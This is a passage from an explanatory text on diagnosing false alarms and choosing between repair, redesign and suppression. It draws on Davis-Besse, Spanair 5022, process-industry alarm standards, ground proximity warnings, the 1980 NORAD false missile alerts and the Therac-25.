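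The deposits also hid the metal that inspectors needed to examine. Inspectors had to look at the head through small drainage holes near its edge and could not see the nozzles at the top properly. Staff had first requested larger openings in 1990, but the plant repeatedly deferred the work. Cleaning the head completely and inspecting the bare metal would have directly tested whether the nozzles were leaking, but the acid and the poor access prevented it.

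The plant's boric acid corrosion programme also left the nozzles off its list of likely places for leaks, although it included the flanges. The nozzles should have been listed, because one had leaked at a French reactor in 1991 and the industry had discussed the problem ever since. In 2001 the regulator warned of cracked nozzles at reactors of the same make as Davis-Besse. According to FENOC, staff still did not thoroughly re-examine what they knew about their own reactor head.

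They treated the filters, the air coolers, the rising leakage and the red deposits as separate problems, each with several possible explanations. A single log of all four would have made it easier to see that a nozzle leak could explain them all.

This account warrants some caution because it is the operator's own, completed within about six weeks of finding the cavity. The important clues are also easier to pick out once the answer is known. FENOC was not sure that anyone could have used the signs in the containment to find the damage in time to prevent the worst of it.

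However, its investigators did follow the last step of the diagnosis. They recorded that the nozzle explanation did not account for the air coolers, and offered possible reasons without claiming to have proved any. One was that the growing cavity might have made the leak produce coarser particles, which settled before reaching the coolers. They also called the cracking mechanism a "probable cause" rather than a root cause, because they were unlikely to recover enough physical evidence to confirm it.

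### Spanair 5022: an overheating probe

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 airliner crashed just after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels that give the wings extra lift at low speed, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. Earlier that day technicians had dealt with what looked like a minor fault in a temperature probe.

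The probe measures the outside air temperature and has an electric heater to prevent ice. The heater should run only in flight. If it comes on while the aircraft is on the ground, too little air flows past the probe to cool it, and the reading climbs far above the real temperature.

*Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, by the Spanish accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), describes the wiring. Switches on the nose landing gear detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, and 20 relays (electrically operated switches) pass this information to other systems. Relay R2-5 controls the probe heater and serves three other systems, including the take-off warning. The last column shows what the wiring implies would happen if R2-5 stayed in its flight position while the aircraft was on the ground.

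| System that R2-5 serves | Effect on the ground if the relay is in its flight position |
|---|---|
| Temperature probe heater | The heater runs and the reading climbs |
| Take-off warning | No alarm sounds if the aircraft is wrongly set up for take-off |
| Message about the electronics cooling fans | The message may be wrong |
| Link between the left and right electrical supplies | The relay does not block the link when it should |

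An overheating probe was therefore a possible, but not certain, sign that the take-off warning was not working. A single moving part inside the relay operates all four sets of contacts, so if that part sticks, all four systems should receive the wrong information. If only the heater's contacts are faulty, the other three systems should work normally.

The flight data recorder registered high probe temperatures on the ground six times between 18 and 20 August. Crews recorded three of these in the aircraft's logbook, two of them only after the flight. The logbook was also a poor aid to diagnosis because of how entries were written. CIAIAC reviewed six months of entries, excluding routine inspections, and found that about 76% did not refer to the relevant maintenance instructions.

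On 19 August a technician in Madrid checked the probe after a crew reported the fault. The reading was normal, the probe was not hot to the touch, and the heater was drawing no current. He then opened two circuit breakers to simulate flight and confirmed that the heater came on. This test could reveal little about the reported fault, because a heater that wrongly ran on the ground would also run in flight. That night in Barcelona, other technicians again found no current on the ground and got satisfactory results from a test in the maintenance manual.

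These normal results should have been only partly reassuring. Of the ten departures that CIAIAC lists up to the first attempt to take off on 20 August, six had a high reading and four did not. Suppose each technician's check had the same 60% chance of catching the fault. Someone who was 90% sure that the aircraft had an intermittent fault should still have been about 78% sure after one normal check and 59% sure after two independent ones. The real checks may have been even less informative, because all six high readings came before take-off, whereas the technicians examined the aircraft while it was parked after a flight.

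On 20 August the reading reached 104 °C as the aircraft taxied to the runway, and the crew returned to the parking area. This time a technician measured current in the heater while the aircraft was on the ground. The fault was present, so he could have tested the relay and the other systems it served.

He turned instead to the minimum equipment list, which specifies what may be inoperative when an aircraft departs. It allowed flight without a working probe heater if the crew did not expect icing, and required a repair within ten days. With his supervisor's agreement, he proposed cutting the heater's power by pulling a circuit breaker, and the captain accepted. The technicians pulled the breaker, confirmed that the current had stopped and labelled the temperature display "inoperative".

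This list item was for a heater that did not work. The heater on this aircraft worked, but at the wrong time, and cutting its power made it match the item. Running at the wrong time was evidence about whatever should have turned the heater off. The technician told investigators that he had not thought to consult the maintenance manual and had not suspected a link with the take-off warning. The manual's fault-finding section covered only a heater that failed to warm the probe in flight, but a diagram in the same chapter showed the heater's connection to R2-5.

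The aircraft taxied out again an hour after the first attempt. On the first taxi, the recorder had shown the flaps at 11 degrees, so they would not have triggered a working take-off warning. On the second taxi, they were at 0. The pilots missed this in several checks, and no warning sounded during the take-off run.

CIAIAC concluded that the aircraft stalled and crashed because the pilots did not set the flaps and slats and no warning alerted them. It could not establish why the warning failed. A fault in R2-5 could explain both the overheating and the missing warning, but nobody has proved that it caused either on this aircraft.

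The recorder data make a failure of the whole left side of the ground-sensing system less likely. Such a failure should have made the left engine idle at the faster rate meant for flight, but both engines idled normally on the ground before the accident. The problem may therefore have been confined to one relay or to the circuits beyond it, but the data do not show which.

*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012), a summary of the Spanish report in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, states that pulling the breaker, which cut power to the heater, would not have affected the take-off warning. However, the technicians had removed the only sign in the cockpit that pointed to relay R2-5. If the relay was still in the wrong position on the second taxi, the temperature reading could no longer show it.

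The breaker also supplied power to the panel that calculates engine thrust limits, which the automatic throttle needs for take-off. The first officer returned several times to the question of whether the automatic throttle would work. According to Lacagnina, investigators thought this preoccupation contributed to the breakdown in coordination between the pilots.

### What was already known about the relay

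Boeing, which took over the aircraft's original manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, told investigators about cases from 2000 to 2008 in which replacing relay R2-5 had solved a problem. Lacagnina reports 13 failures of the take-off warning, 71 overheating probes, and 4 cases with both faults. In some cases, technicians found the relay stuck in the flight position.

These figures show that a bad relay could cause either fault or both at once. They leave out probes that overheated for other reasons, so they do not show how often an overheating probe meant a bad relay. They also omit the number of flights, so they cannot show how common the faults were.

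If the three counts do not overlap, 75 cases involved an overheating probe, and the take-off warning had also failed in 4 of them, or about 5%. The true share may have been higher, because crews can see an overheating probe on the display but discover a failed take-off warning only if they test it or set the aircraft up wrongly. Testing the warning only when the probe overheated would have missed many failures, since 13 of the 17 occurred without reported overheating.

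McDonnell Douglas recommended testing the take-off warning before every flight. Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day, so the crew had probably checked it in Barcelona but not in Madrid. The minimum equipment list did not permit departure with the warning out of order. A failed test at the parking stand would therefore have grounded the aircraft until someone repaired the warning, but an intermittent fault could still have returned after a successful test.

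### Two questions before accepting a cause

Before accepting a cause, an investigator should ask what else the suspected part serves. At Madrid, the wiring diagram showed that the part suspected in a minor heater fault also served a critical alarm, which was a reason to test that alarm. The same question applies to anything a technician plans to disconnect, such as the breaker that also supplied the thrust panel. At Davis-Besse, the fan near the clogged monitor drew air from around the control rod flanges and some from around the nozzles below, so dust from that fan was as consistent with a nozzle leak as with a flange leak.

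The investigator should also ask which observation the proposed cause does not explain. At Davis-Besse the proposed cause did not explain the rust, and at Madrid "heater inoperative" did not explain why the probe reached 104 °C on the ground.

An investigation should continue if an observation is incompatible with the accepted cause. A flange leak could not have put rust on the filters, so the flanges were at most part of the answer. When an observation is compatible with the cause but remains unexplained, the investigator can accept the cause provisionally and record the question as open. For example, a nozzle leak could have stopped fouling the air coolers for several reasons, although FENOC could not say which was right.

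People under pressure to restore service may have little chance to ask either question. Spanair had authorised a replacement aircraft, but the crew chose to wait for the technicians' verdict. The airline's maintenance chief at Madrid told investigators that consulting the maintenance manual would have meant taking the aircraft out of service, but using the minimum equipment list would not. CIAIAC's recommendations, as Lacagnina summarises them, included a requirement to identify the source of a malfunction before using the list.

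## Choosing between repair, redesign and suppression

The cause of a false alarm narrows the choice of remedy. An unrecognised hazard needs attention, a faulty sensor needs repair, and a wrong rule needs correcting. If the alarm responds to a harmless event, such as steam near a smoke detector, nothing is broken, so the owner has to redesign the alarm or suppress it.

Redesign is a kind of repair that changes how the alarm works instead of restoring it to its original state. *How well are you managing your Fire Alarm System?*, advice to building managers from the British fire service Humberside Fire, uses research figures from 2014 to compare ways of preventing false fire alarms. It lists an improvement of 70% for fitting multi-sensor detectors, 40% for using detectors suited to their location and 6% for more rigorous maintenance. The figures for all the listed measures add up to more than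 100%, so their effects must overlap. The gap between redesign and maintenance still makes sense, because steam can set off a smoke detector even when it is clean.

Deleting an alarm that needs no response from the operator is also a redesign. The system can still record the event without sounding an alarm, or notify someone who does need to respond, such as a maintenance technician.

### Five questions

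Repair and redesign take time and money, so people often consider suppression as a substitute or a stopgap. Five questions help to decide whether it is acceptable:

1. Is the cause known?
2. What would a missed hazard cost?
3. Is there an independent safeguard?
4. Can the suppression be undone?
5. How long will the repair take?

When the cause of an alarm is unknown, nobody can tell what suppressing it will hide. At Davis-Besse, the clogged filters that looked like a nuisance were evidence of a corroding reactor head. The harm from a miss is also uncertain, because the fault may affect more than the alarm that exposed it.

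A safeguard is independent of an alarm only if it still works when a fault silences the alarm. The Washington Metro controllers' screens were not independent, because they used the same track circuits as the alarms. A safeguard also has to work in time, and at Fort Totten the train operator's view of the track did not give enough warning.

Staff can restore a software setting within minutes if someone recorded the old value, but they cannot recover evidence that the system discarded while the alarm was off. Long suppressions also change behaviour, because people who joined after the alarm was suppressed may not know it existed.

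The longer an alarm is suppressed, the more missed hazards should be expected. The risk may be tolerable for one shift but unacceptable for a year, and there is little reason to take it at all if the repair takes ten minutes.

The table applies the questions to three alarms from earlier sections.

| | Repeated notice of atrial fibrillation in a patient who always has it | Track circuit B2-304 | Overheating probe at Madrid |
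|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause known? | Yes, and staff already know about the condition | No | No, only that the heater ran on the ground |
| Cost of a miss | Low | A collision | Low for the probe, but a crash if the same fault silenced the take-off warning |
| Independent safeguard | Hardly needed | The train operator's view of the track | The pilots' own checks of the flaps |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, by changing a setting | Yes, by changing the software | Yes, by resetting a circuit breaker |
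| Time to repair | Nothing to repair | Unknown until someone finds the cause | Long enough to take the aircraft out of service |
| Reasonable choice | Silence the notice | Keep trains out of the section until technicians find the fault | Test the take-off warning, and find the fault before flying |

All three suppressions were easy to reverse, so reversibility alone does not make a suppression safe. Reversibility helps only if someone has a reason to reverse the suppression before the hazard appears. For the track circuit and the probe, the operator could have stopped using the equipment instead of repairing it or suppressing the alarm. That is expensive but does not depend on a correct diagnosis.

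### A cost comparison

If the cause is known and the harm is mostly financial, the choice can be made by arithmetic. Suppose an alarm guards against a hazard that occurs twice a year, and a proposed filter would remove 400 false alarms a year. If each false alarm costs an average of $200 in staff time and interrupted work, the filter would save $80,000 a year.

The filter would also raise the share of hazards that the alarm misses from 2% to 12%. With two hazards a year, that is 0.2 extra misses a year, or one every five years. The filter therefore pays off only if a miss costs less than $400,000, which is the $80,000 annual saving divided by 0.2.

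An independent safeguard raises the limit. If it catches 90% of the hazards that the alarm misses, only 0.02 extra hazards a year get past both, and the filter saves money as long as each one costs less than $4 million. But if half of the extra misses come from a fault that also disables the safeguard, it catches only 45% of them, and the limit drops to about $730,000.

The calculation so far assumes that staff answer every alarm. Suppose instead that they answer 60% of alarms now, because nearly all are false, and would answer 90% once the false alarms were gone. In the table, the share of hazards handled is the product of the other two columns.

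| | Hazards that raise an alarm | Alarms answered | Hazards handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| Add the filter | 88% | 90% | 79% |
| Repair the cause | 98% | 90% | 88% |

The filter is now the better choice, however serious a miss is, because it reduces both false alarms and the number of hazards that nobody handles. This is the best general argument for suppression.

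But the argument depends on the response rate rising from 60% to 90%. With the filter, the rate has to reach about 67% for people to handle as many hazards as before. If it stays at 60%, the share of hazards handled falls to 53%. The hospital and air traffic studies give little evidence for such a rise, and a filter might bring no improvement for the controllers Wickens and colleagues studied.

It also matters why staff ignore the alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), guidance for offshore oil and gas installations, describes fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation. Four hundred false alarms a year is far fewer, about one a day. If staff ignore them, the likely reason is that the alarm is nearly always wrong, and they may need to see it give correct warnings before they trust it again. If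 they ignore it because a hundred other alarms are sounding, filtering this one will not help much.

In the table, repair does better than the filter because it removes the false alarms without increasing the misses. With two hazards a year, repair leaves about 0.18 fewer hazards unhandled per year than the filter does. If each unhandled hazard costs $1 million, repair saves about $180,000 more a year than the filter, and those extra savings would cover a $300,000 repair in 20 months.

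The filter and the repair can also be combined. If the repair takes six months, the filter will protect people better than the unfiltered alarm during that time, provided the assumed response rates are right. The filter should come off when the repair is finished, because it would then cause misses without preventing any false alarms. But because the filter hides the problem, the repair may lose its urgency and never happen.

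### When the false alarms are not false

Both calculations assume that there are two hazards a year and that all 400 alarms are false. If some of those alarms come from an unrecognised fault, both assumptions are wrong.

Suppose 4 of the 400 alarms, or 1%, warn of real hazards that nobody has identified. That makes six hazards a year, and the filter hides all four of the new ones. If staff would have dealt with those four by answering the alarms, the filter causes 4.2 extra misses a year instead of 0.2. It is then worth using only if a miss costs less than about $19,000, down from $400,000.

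Better staff response does not justify the filter either. Without it, staff would answer 60% of alarms and handle about 60% of the six hazards. With it, they would answer 90% of the remaining alarms but handle only 26% of the hazards. Their records would still show the share of hazards handled rising from 59% to 79%, because the records would include only the two hazards everyone knew about.

Checking a sample of the alarms may not reveal the error. If an investigator picks 100 of the 400 at random and judges each one correctly, there is still about a 31% chance that the sample will contain none of the four real warnings. An investigator who knows what causes the alarms can do better by checking whether that cause was present each time. A cost comparison should come after the diagnosis, because if the cause is unknown, so is the number of hazards, and a limit as precise as $400,000 has little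 basis.

### What the alarm standards allow

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have written rules for suppressing alarms. The main international standard is the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of the standard that BSI published in Britain as BS EN 62682. It includes changes from the American standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The IEC also tried to keep its terms and practices consistent with EEMUA 191 (third edition, 2013), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association.

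The IEC standard treats shelving, suppression by design and removal from service as separate kinds of suppression. They differ mainly in who or what silences the alarm, and why.

An operator shelves an alarm to hide it temporarily. In the Norwegian guidance, a shelved alarm moves to a separate list and cannot reappear on the main one until someone unshelves it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls this a "last resort" for irrelevant alarms that better design has failed to catch. The IEC standard has requirements for recording shelved alarms and provisions for reviewing them at shift changes, when an incoming operator might otherwise not know which alarms are hidden. Shelving records can also guide repair, since an alarm that operators shelve every week probably has a fault or should not exist.

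Suppression by design happens automatically when the state of the plant makes an alarm irrelevant. During an emergency shutdown, for example, pumps stop and pressures fall as intended. Alarms for those changes would not help the operator, but an alarm for a valve that fails to close would be important. The Norwegian guidance recommends hiding only the expected alarms. It describes more than ten alarms a minute in a major upset as excessive and likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion and fires there in 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

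This kind of suppression is only as reliable as the signal that indicates the plant's state, so the directorate prohibits suppressing an alarm on the basis of an unreliable signal. The take-off warning on the Spanair MD-82 shows the risk. It was designed to stay silent in flight, but it would also stay silent on the runway if relay R2-5 stuck in the flight position.

Staff take an alarm out of service when, for example, its sensor is broken or under maintenance. The IEC standard treats this as part of maintenance and sets requirements for returning the alarm to service. This matters because a change in plant state will not restore the alarm, and an operator who never sees it has no reminder to ask for it.

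The Norwegian guidance would let operators change non-critical alarms easily but require special authorisation for critical ones. It suggests that the system should require a name, a reason and an expected duration before accepting a change. These details provide a basis for the registers and expiry dates that limit a suppression. The guidance also recommends keeping every suppressed alarm available to staff in the detailed displays and the log.

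The guidance also recommends against relying on a "silent control room" button, which would mute or reduce all alarms for a limited time during a severe upset. The button could hide the faults that make the alarm system unusable. If a plant installs one anyway, safety-critical alarms must still sound.

### Alarms that count as safeguards

Some alarms need stricter treatment because a company relies on them to show that its plant is safe. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, recognises BS EN 62682 as relevant good practice and explains its category of "highly managed alarms". These need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than general alarms. The standard also has separate provisions for shelving them and taking them out of service.

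In HSE's scheme, one class of these alarms reduces the risk of an accident by a factor of up to 10, and another by more than 10. To achieve a factor of 10, the sensor, the alarm and the operator's response together can fail no more than 10% of the time.

None of the choices in the cost comparison meets that standard. If the company leaves the alarm alone, 41% of hazards go unhandled, so the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.4. The filter raises that factor to about 4.8, and the repair raises it to about 8.5. If the company's safety case assumes a factor of 10, the company would have to improve the response rate or add another safeguard even after repairing the cause.

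### Changed settings at Boston Medical Center

Changing an alarm's settings is often the cheapest remedy. The best-known evidence for it is a pilot study at Boston Medical Center, which Whalen and colleagues published in the *Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing* in 2014.

The pilot took place in a telemetry area, where hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms from a distance. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* reports that the pilot needed no new technology or capital investment, and that its success led the hospital to use the same approach in its nine other telemetry areas. The team advised other hospitals to study their own alarm data over time and to watch how nurses deal with alarms from day to day. A hospital that follows this advice would diagnose its alarm problem before choosing settings.

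The hospital later standardised the alarms on all its inpatient medical and surgical units, according to AMN Healthcare, a staffing company that interviewed members of the team. One of them, Piepenbrink, said the hospital had addressed the cause of the problem and still captured and displayed all important alarms. Whalen credited the involvement of frontline staff and said patients were much safer.

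A change of this kind does well on the five questions. Staff can reverse it quickly, and it takes less time than replacing equipment. It also plausibly addresses the cause of the correct but useless alarms that Drew and colleagues found in San Francisco, because the setting itself was the mistake. But wider limits might also silence some false alarms caused by weak heartbeat signals or pacemakers without correcting the monitor's misreading.

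The claim about safety is harder to establish than a fall in the number of alarms. The people who vouched for it had run the project, and serious events are rare enough that few may occur during a pilot in one area. If, for example, 20 patients have a dangerous rhythm during a pilot and the new settings have a 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 36% chance that none will be missed. The later expansion gave the hospital more patients to learn from, but it could learn about misses only if someone looked for them.

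Other hospitals may also get different results. A hospital whose monitors already have sensible limits has fewer useless alarms to remove, and one that copies Boston's settings without studying its own patients could silence alarms its nurses need. Before adopting new limits, a hospital could test them on its stored heart recordings and have clinicians review every event that only the old limits would have flagged.

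## Repairing the cause and proving that it is gone

Engineers can repair the cause of a false alarm at four levels: the component, the input data, the detection rule or the design of the whole system. In the engine-fire example, replacing chafed wiring repairs a component, and correcting the threshold changes the detection rule. Adding a second thermometer improves the input data because the processing unit can then compare two readings. Moving the hot-air duct away from the sensing element changes the design so that a leak from the duct no longer heats the element.

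Replacing the wiring in one aircraft removes one fault there, but the same wiring in the rest of the fleet can still chafe. A design change can make a family of faults harmless, but it usually costs more, takes longer and may introduce faults of its own. After a repair at any level, someone has to show that it worked.

### Ground proximity warnings

Ground proximity warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Airlines began installing them in the 1970s. The early ones relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it and gives no information about the ground ahead.

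That gap led to false alarms. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 150 knots over ground that rises one foot in every ten. Its height above the ground shrinks by about 1,500 feet a minute, as it would if the aircraft were descending at that rate towards flat ground. A warning is false if the slope ends in a low ridge, but correct if it continues up into a mountain. The altimeter readings are identical until the aircraft reaches the top of the ridge, so no threshold could separate the two cases in time.

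The same gap led to missed alarms. The early system could not detect a sharp change in the terrain ahead, such as a mountain, according to *Don Bateman, 'Father' Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*, Aviation Week's obituary of the Honeywell engineer who invented the system.

Landings posed another problem, because every normal landing brings the aircraft close to the ground. The FAA (2000) listed continued operation in the landing configuration among the improvements when it required a successor to the early system. On 26 July 2002, a Federal Express Boeing 727 hit trees and crashed short of the runway at Tallahassee, Florida, during a night approach. Its older warning system met the requirements of the time but gave no warning, because it was not designed to detect that an aircraft was too low on approach to a runway.

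At certain airports, the terrain under a normal approach caused nuisance or missed alerts. Honeywell's *MK V & MK VII EGPWS Pilot Guide* (2000) describes a feature called envelope modulation that automatically adjusts the alarm at listed locations. At some, it extends the protection, and at others it makes the alarm less sensitive so that a normal approach over a known ridge does not set it off.

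Desensitising the alarm at one airport suppresses warnings only there, so it is much safer than raising the threshold everywhere. But an aircraft that really is too low over that ridge may get its warning later or not at all. A position error could also cause the system to apply the relaxed rule in the wrong place.

The repair came in 1996 with the enhanced ground proximity warning system. Honeywell Aerospace credits the system's predictive alerts to the addition of GPS and a worldwide digital map of terrain heights. The computer projects the aircraft's path and compares it with the stored heights ahead, so a low ridge and a mountain now give different results. It also stores runway positions, so it can warn a crew who have set the aircraft up for landing but are too low to reach the runway.

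This was mainly a repair to the input data. The added terrain data separates harmless approaches from dangerous ones, so it can reduce false alarms and missed alarms at the same time, which moving a threshold cannot do. Some countries would not release their terrain data, and Bateman hired college students to search German maps from the First World War.

A repair that consists of data lasts only as long as the data stay accurate. In *Indispensable Upgrades*, Bateman (2008) traced many unwanted alerts to airlines that had not updated their software. Those updates also refresh the stored terrain and runway data, which many airlines had never updated since installing the equipment. More than half of the 18,000 large jets with the enhanced system also lacked a direct GPS connection. Their units took position from the navigation computer and height from a pressure altimeter, and both can be wrong.

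The same neglect caused missed alarms. In 2006 an aircraft with the enhanced system struck power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway, and no warning sounded. The software was out of date and the unit had no direct GPS. Bateman wrote that the crew would have had more than 30 seconds of warning if both had been corrected. An airline that treated unwanted alerts as just an annoyance would have overlooked evidence that its equipment could also fail to warn a crew flying too close to the ground.

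Honeywell could trace these causes because each unit stores the flight path from 20 seconds before an alert to 10 seconds after it, together with the software and database versions. By 2008 airlines had contributed records covering more than 11 million departures. Engineers used these records to correct runway positions and improve the detection rule. Bateman criticised a US study of unwanted alerts for leaving out the software version and the source of the position data, the two factors he considered most likely to explain the alerts.

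The published rates are less helpful in showing how well the repair worked. According to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*, flight recordings from the year to March 2006 contained 54 of the most urgent terrain warnings, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) judged 12 of them genuine. That is 3.5 unwanted warnings for each genuine one, but the article gives an overall ratio of seven to one, perhaps because the CAA also used incident reports.

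FlightGlobal also reported a CAA estimate of about 26 alerts per million flights and a Honeywell estimate of up to 60 warnings per million departures. Honeywell based its estimate on 500,000 flights in 2005, so it represents at most about 30 warnings. Bateman puts the rate for aircraft with current software and GPS at fewer than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million. That upper limit is higher than the CAA's estimate for UK flights in general, though the studies may have counted different kinds of alert. None of them compares the old and new systems on similar flights, so they cannot show how far false alarms fell.

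The evidence about missed alarms is more direct. *TAWS* (2006), a report to a US aviation safety group, cites two government studies that found the enhanced system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the past accidents they analysed. Bateman plotted the Tallahassee flight path against two versions of the software. The older version would have given no warning, while the current one with GPS would have warned the crew 20 seconds before impact, enough time to climb away.

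Replaying an accident in this way tests the new detector against a real hazard, which counting flights without warnings cannot do. It does not test the pilots, though, and the CAA was concerned that so many false warnings might make them slow to respond. Bateman also had an interest in the result, since he was recommending upgrades to equipment that his company sold.

### The missile warnings of June 1980

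At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed missile warnings for the other command posts, had no satellite or radar evidence of a launch. SAC ended the alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

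Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported the cause to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip in the device that assembled the messages was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and a single wrong digit was enough to turn a line test into a report of an attack.

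NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Its staff had no way to see what their computers were sending out.

Officers at the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The numbers differed from one post to another and did not change as they would in a real attack, and the sensors had detected nothing. The sensors were an independent safeguard because some of them sent data directly to the command posts over lines that the bad chip could not affect.

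After 3 June, NORAD's staff installed a software trap for the error and returned the computers to that night's configuration, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, the trap did not stop the false messages, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Reproducing the fault helped to locate it and showed that the first remedy did not work, but NORAD had done this on the live warning system.

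In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The Air Force was already preparing a separate facility for safer testing. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, the Air Force built it for $16 million after test data entered the live system and caused a false alert in November 1979. The facility began operating in September 1980.

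Nobody established why the chip had failed. Four laboratories and engineering teams examined tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as a cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, notes that this seems to conflict with the Senate's account of 6 June, and suggests that later attempts to reproduce the error may have failed. Another possible explanation is that the whole system reproduced the error on 6 June, but the circuit worked normally when later tested alone.

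Replacing the chip would have been a weak repair in any case. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), an August memo, Brown wrote that the system contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the one that had failed. NORAD could not redesign and replace them quickly, and without knowing how the first had failed, nobody could predict which would fail next. Brown also identified two other contributors, programs with too little error checking and the lack of any way for NORAD's staff to inspect outgoing messages. He wrote that correcting any one of the three problems beforehand would have prevented the false alerts or helped resolve them sooner.

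Most of the changes therefore dealt with what would happen when another circuit failed.

| Change | Effect if another circuit corrupts a message |
|---|---|
| Line tests use a separate format that contains no missile numbers | A wrong digit spoils a test message but does not report an attack |
| Programs trace each message and apply a stronger error check | The computers can detect that the message has changed |
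| NORAD has a display and an alarm for outgoing warnings | Staff can see a false warning and tell the other command posts |
| SAC's duty officer usually compares NORAD's data with direct sensor data | A warning from NORAD alone is less likely to send crews to their aircraft |

The error check took the longest. A simple parity check records whether a block of binary data contains an odd or even number of 1s. It detects one wrong digit but misses two, because they cancel out. In June the computers had also been removing such checks and adding new ones as messages passed between them. If a message changed after one check was removed and before the next was added, the new check would match the corrupted message.

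NORAD corrected that practice, but Brown still expected simple checks to let some false messages through if the same fault recurred. He chose a cyclic redundancy check instead. The sending computer treats the message as a binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a 16-bit remainder, a common length, about 1 in 65,000 randomly scrambled messages would pass. Installing the check kept the main system out of service for another three months.

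Each of these changes could also affect a real warning. A receiver that rejects corrupted messages will also reject a true attack report that a fault has corrupted, and comparing two sources takes time when there may be only minutes to spare. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed a spell of stray data. Testing the new system only with false messages would not have answered their question.

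In 1981 GAO, the congressional audit office, concluded that the changes should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980. Four years later, in its testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO acknowledged that NORAD had addressed the problems but said false events had not stopped. The satellites still detected harmless heat sources that resembled missile launches, which a repair to the message system could not prevent, so the continued false events do not mean that the June fault had returned.

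### The Therac-25 microswitch

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The case shows what can happen when a manufacturer announces a repair without first reproducing the fault, although it involved no false alarm.

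AECL could not reproduce the early accidents. It suspected one of the microswitches that reported the position of a turntable inside the machine, and changed the equipment accordingly. In a letter of September 1985, the company claimed that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

Leveson and Turner reproduce an account from staff at a hospital that had received the modifications that month. Because of the claim, the staff did not think the machine could have malfunctioned when a patient there was injured. They had also been told that there had been no other incidents. The claimed repair had thus removed a reason to investigate, and the overdoses continued until January 1987.

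If a part accounts for a share f of the total risk, eliminating every failure of that part reduces the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Fixing a part behind 90% of the risk therefore reduces it by at most a factor of 10. In claiming a factor of 100,000, AECL assumed that the microswitch accounted for at least 99.999% of the risk of an overdose, but it had not shown that the microswitch had caused any overdose.

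*The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the analysts may have reached the figure by combining a typical failure probability for a microswitch with those of the other safety devices, as if each failed independently. Their analysis left out the software, but coding errors turned out to be involved in the accidents, and even a perfect microswitch could not have corrected them.

In February 1987, after discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration, AECL announced further changes, including an electronic circuit, separate from the software, that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Like NORAD's new message format, the circuit did not depend on finding every fault. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

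Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that only partial information is available about how AECL developed and checked the software. AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement would be unsupported even with a complete record, because the company made it before reproducing the fault.

### Four steps to prove a repair

1. Reproduce the false alarm. Use a copy of the system where possible, so that the test does not set off a real response. If the alarm will not sound on demand, record how often it sounds and in what conditions.
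2. Remove the suspected cause and change nothing else. At Rosslyn the Metro's engineers replaced every part of the track circuit at once, and so could not tell which one had been at fault.
3. Recreate the conditions that produced the false alarm and check that it stays silent. If it is safe to do so, put the old part back. If the false alarm returns with the part and disappears again without it, coincidence becomes a poor explanation.
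4. Run challenge tests. These present the real hazard, or a faithful copy of it, to check that the alarm still sounds.

Some faults cannot be reproduced on demand, so the remaining evidence that a repair worked is a period without false alarms. That period should be longer if the false alarms were infrequent before the repair.

### How long the alarm must stay quiet

Suppose that before a repair, an alarm went off falsely once every 10 days on average, at random times. If the repair did nothing, the chance of no false alarm in t days is e^(−t/10). After 30 days that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. In general, an ineffective repair has about a 5% chance of being followed by no false alarms for three times the average interval.

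A partial repair takes longer to rule out. The last column is for a repair that halved the rate, to one false alarm every 20 days.

| Days without a false alarm | Chance if the repair did nothing | Chance if the repair halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
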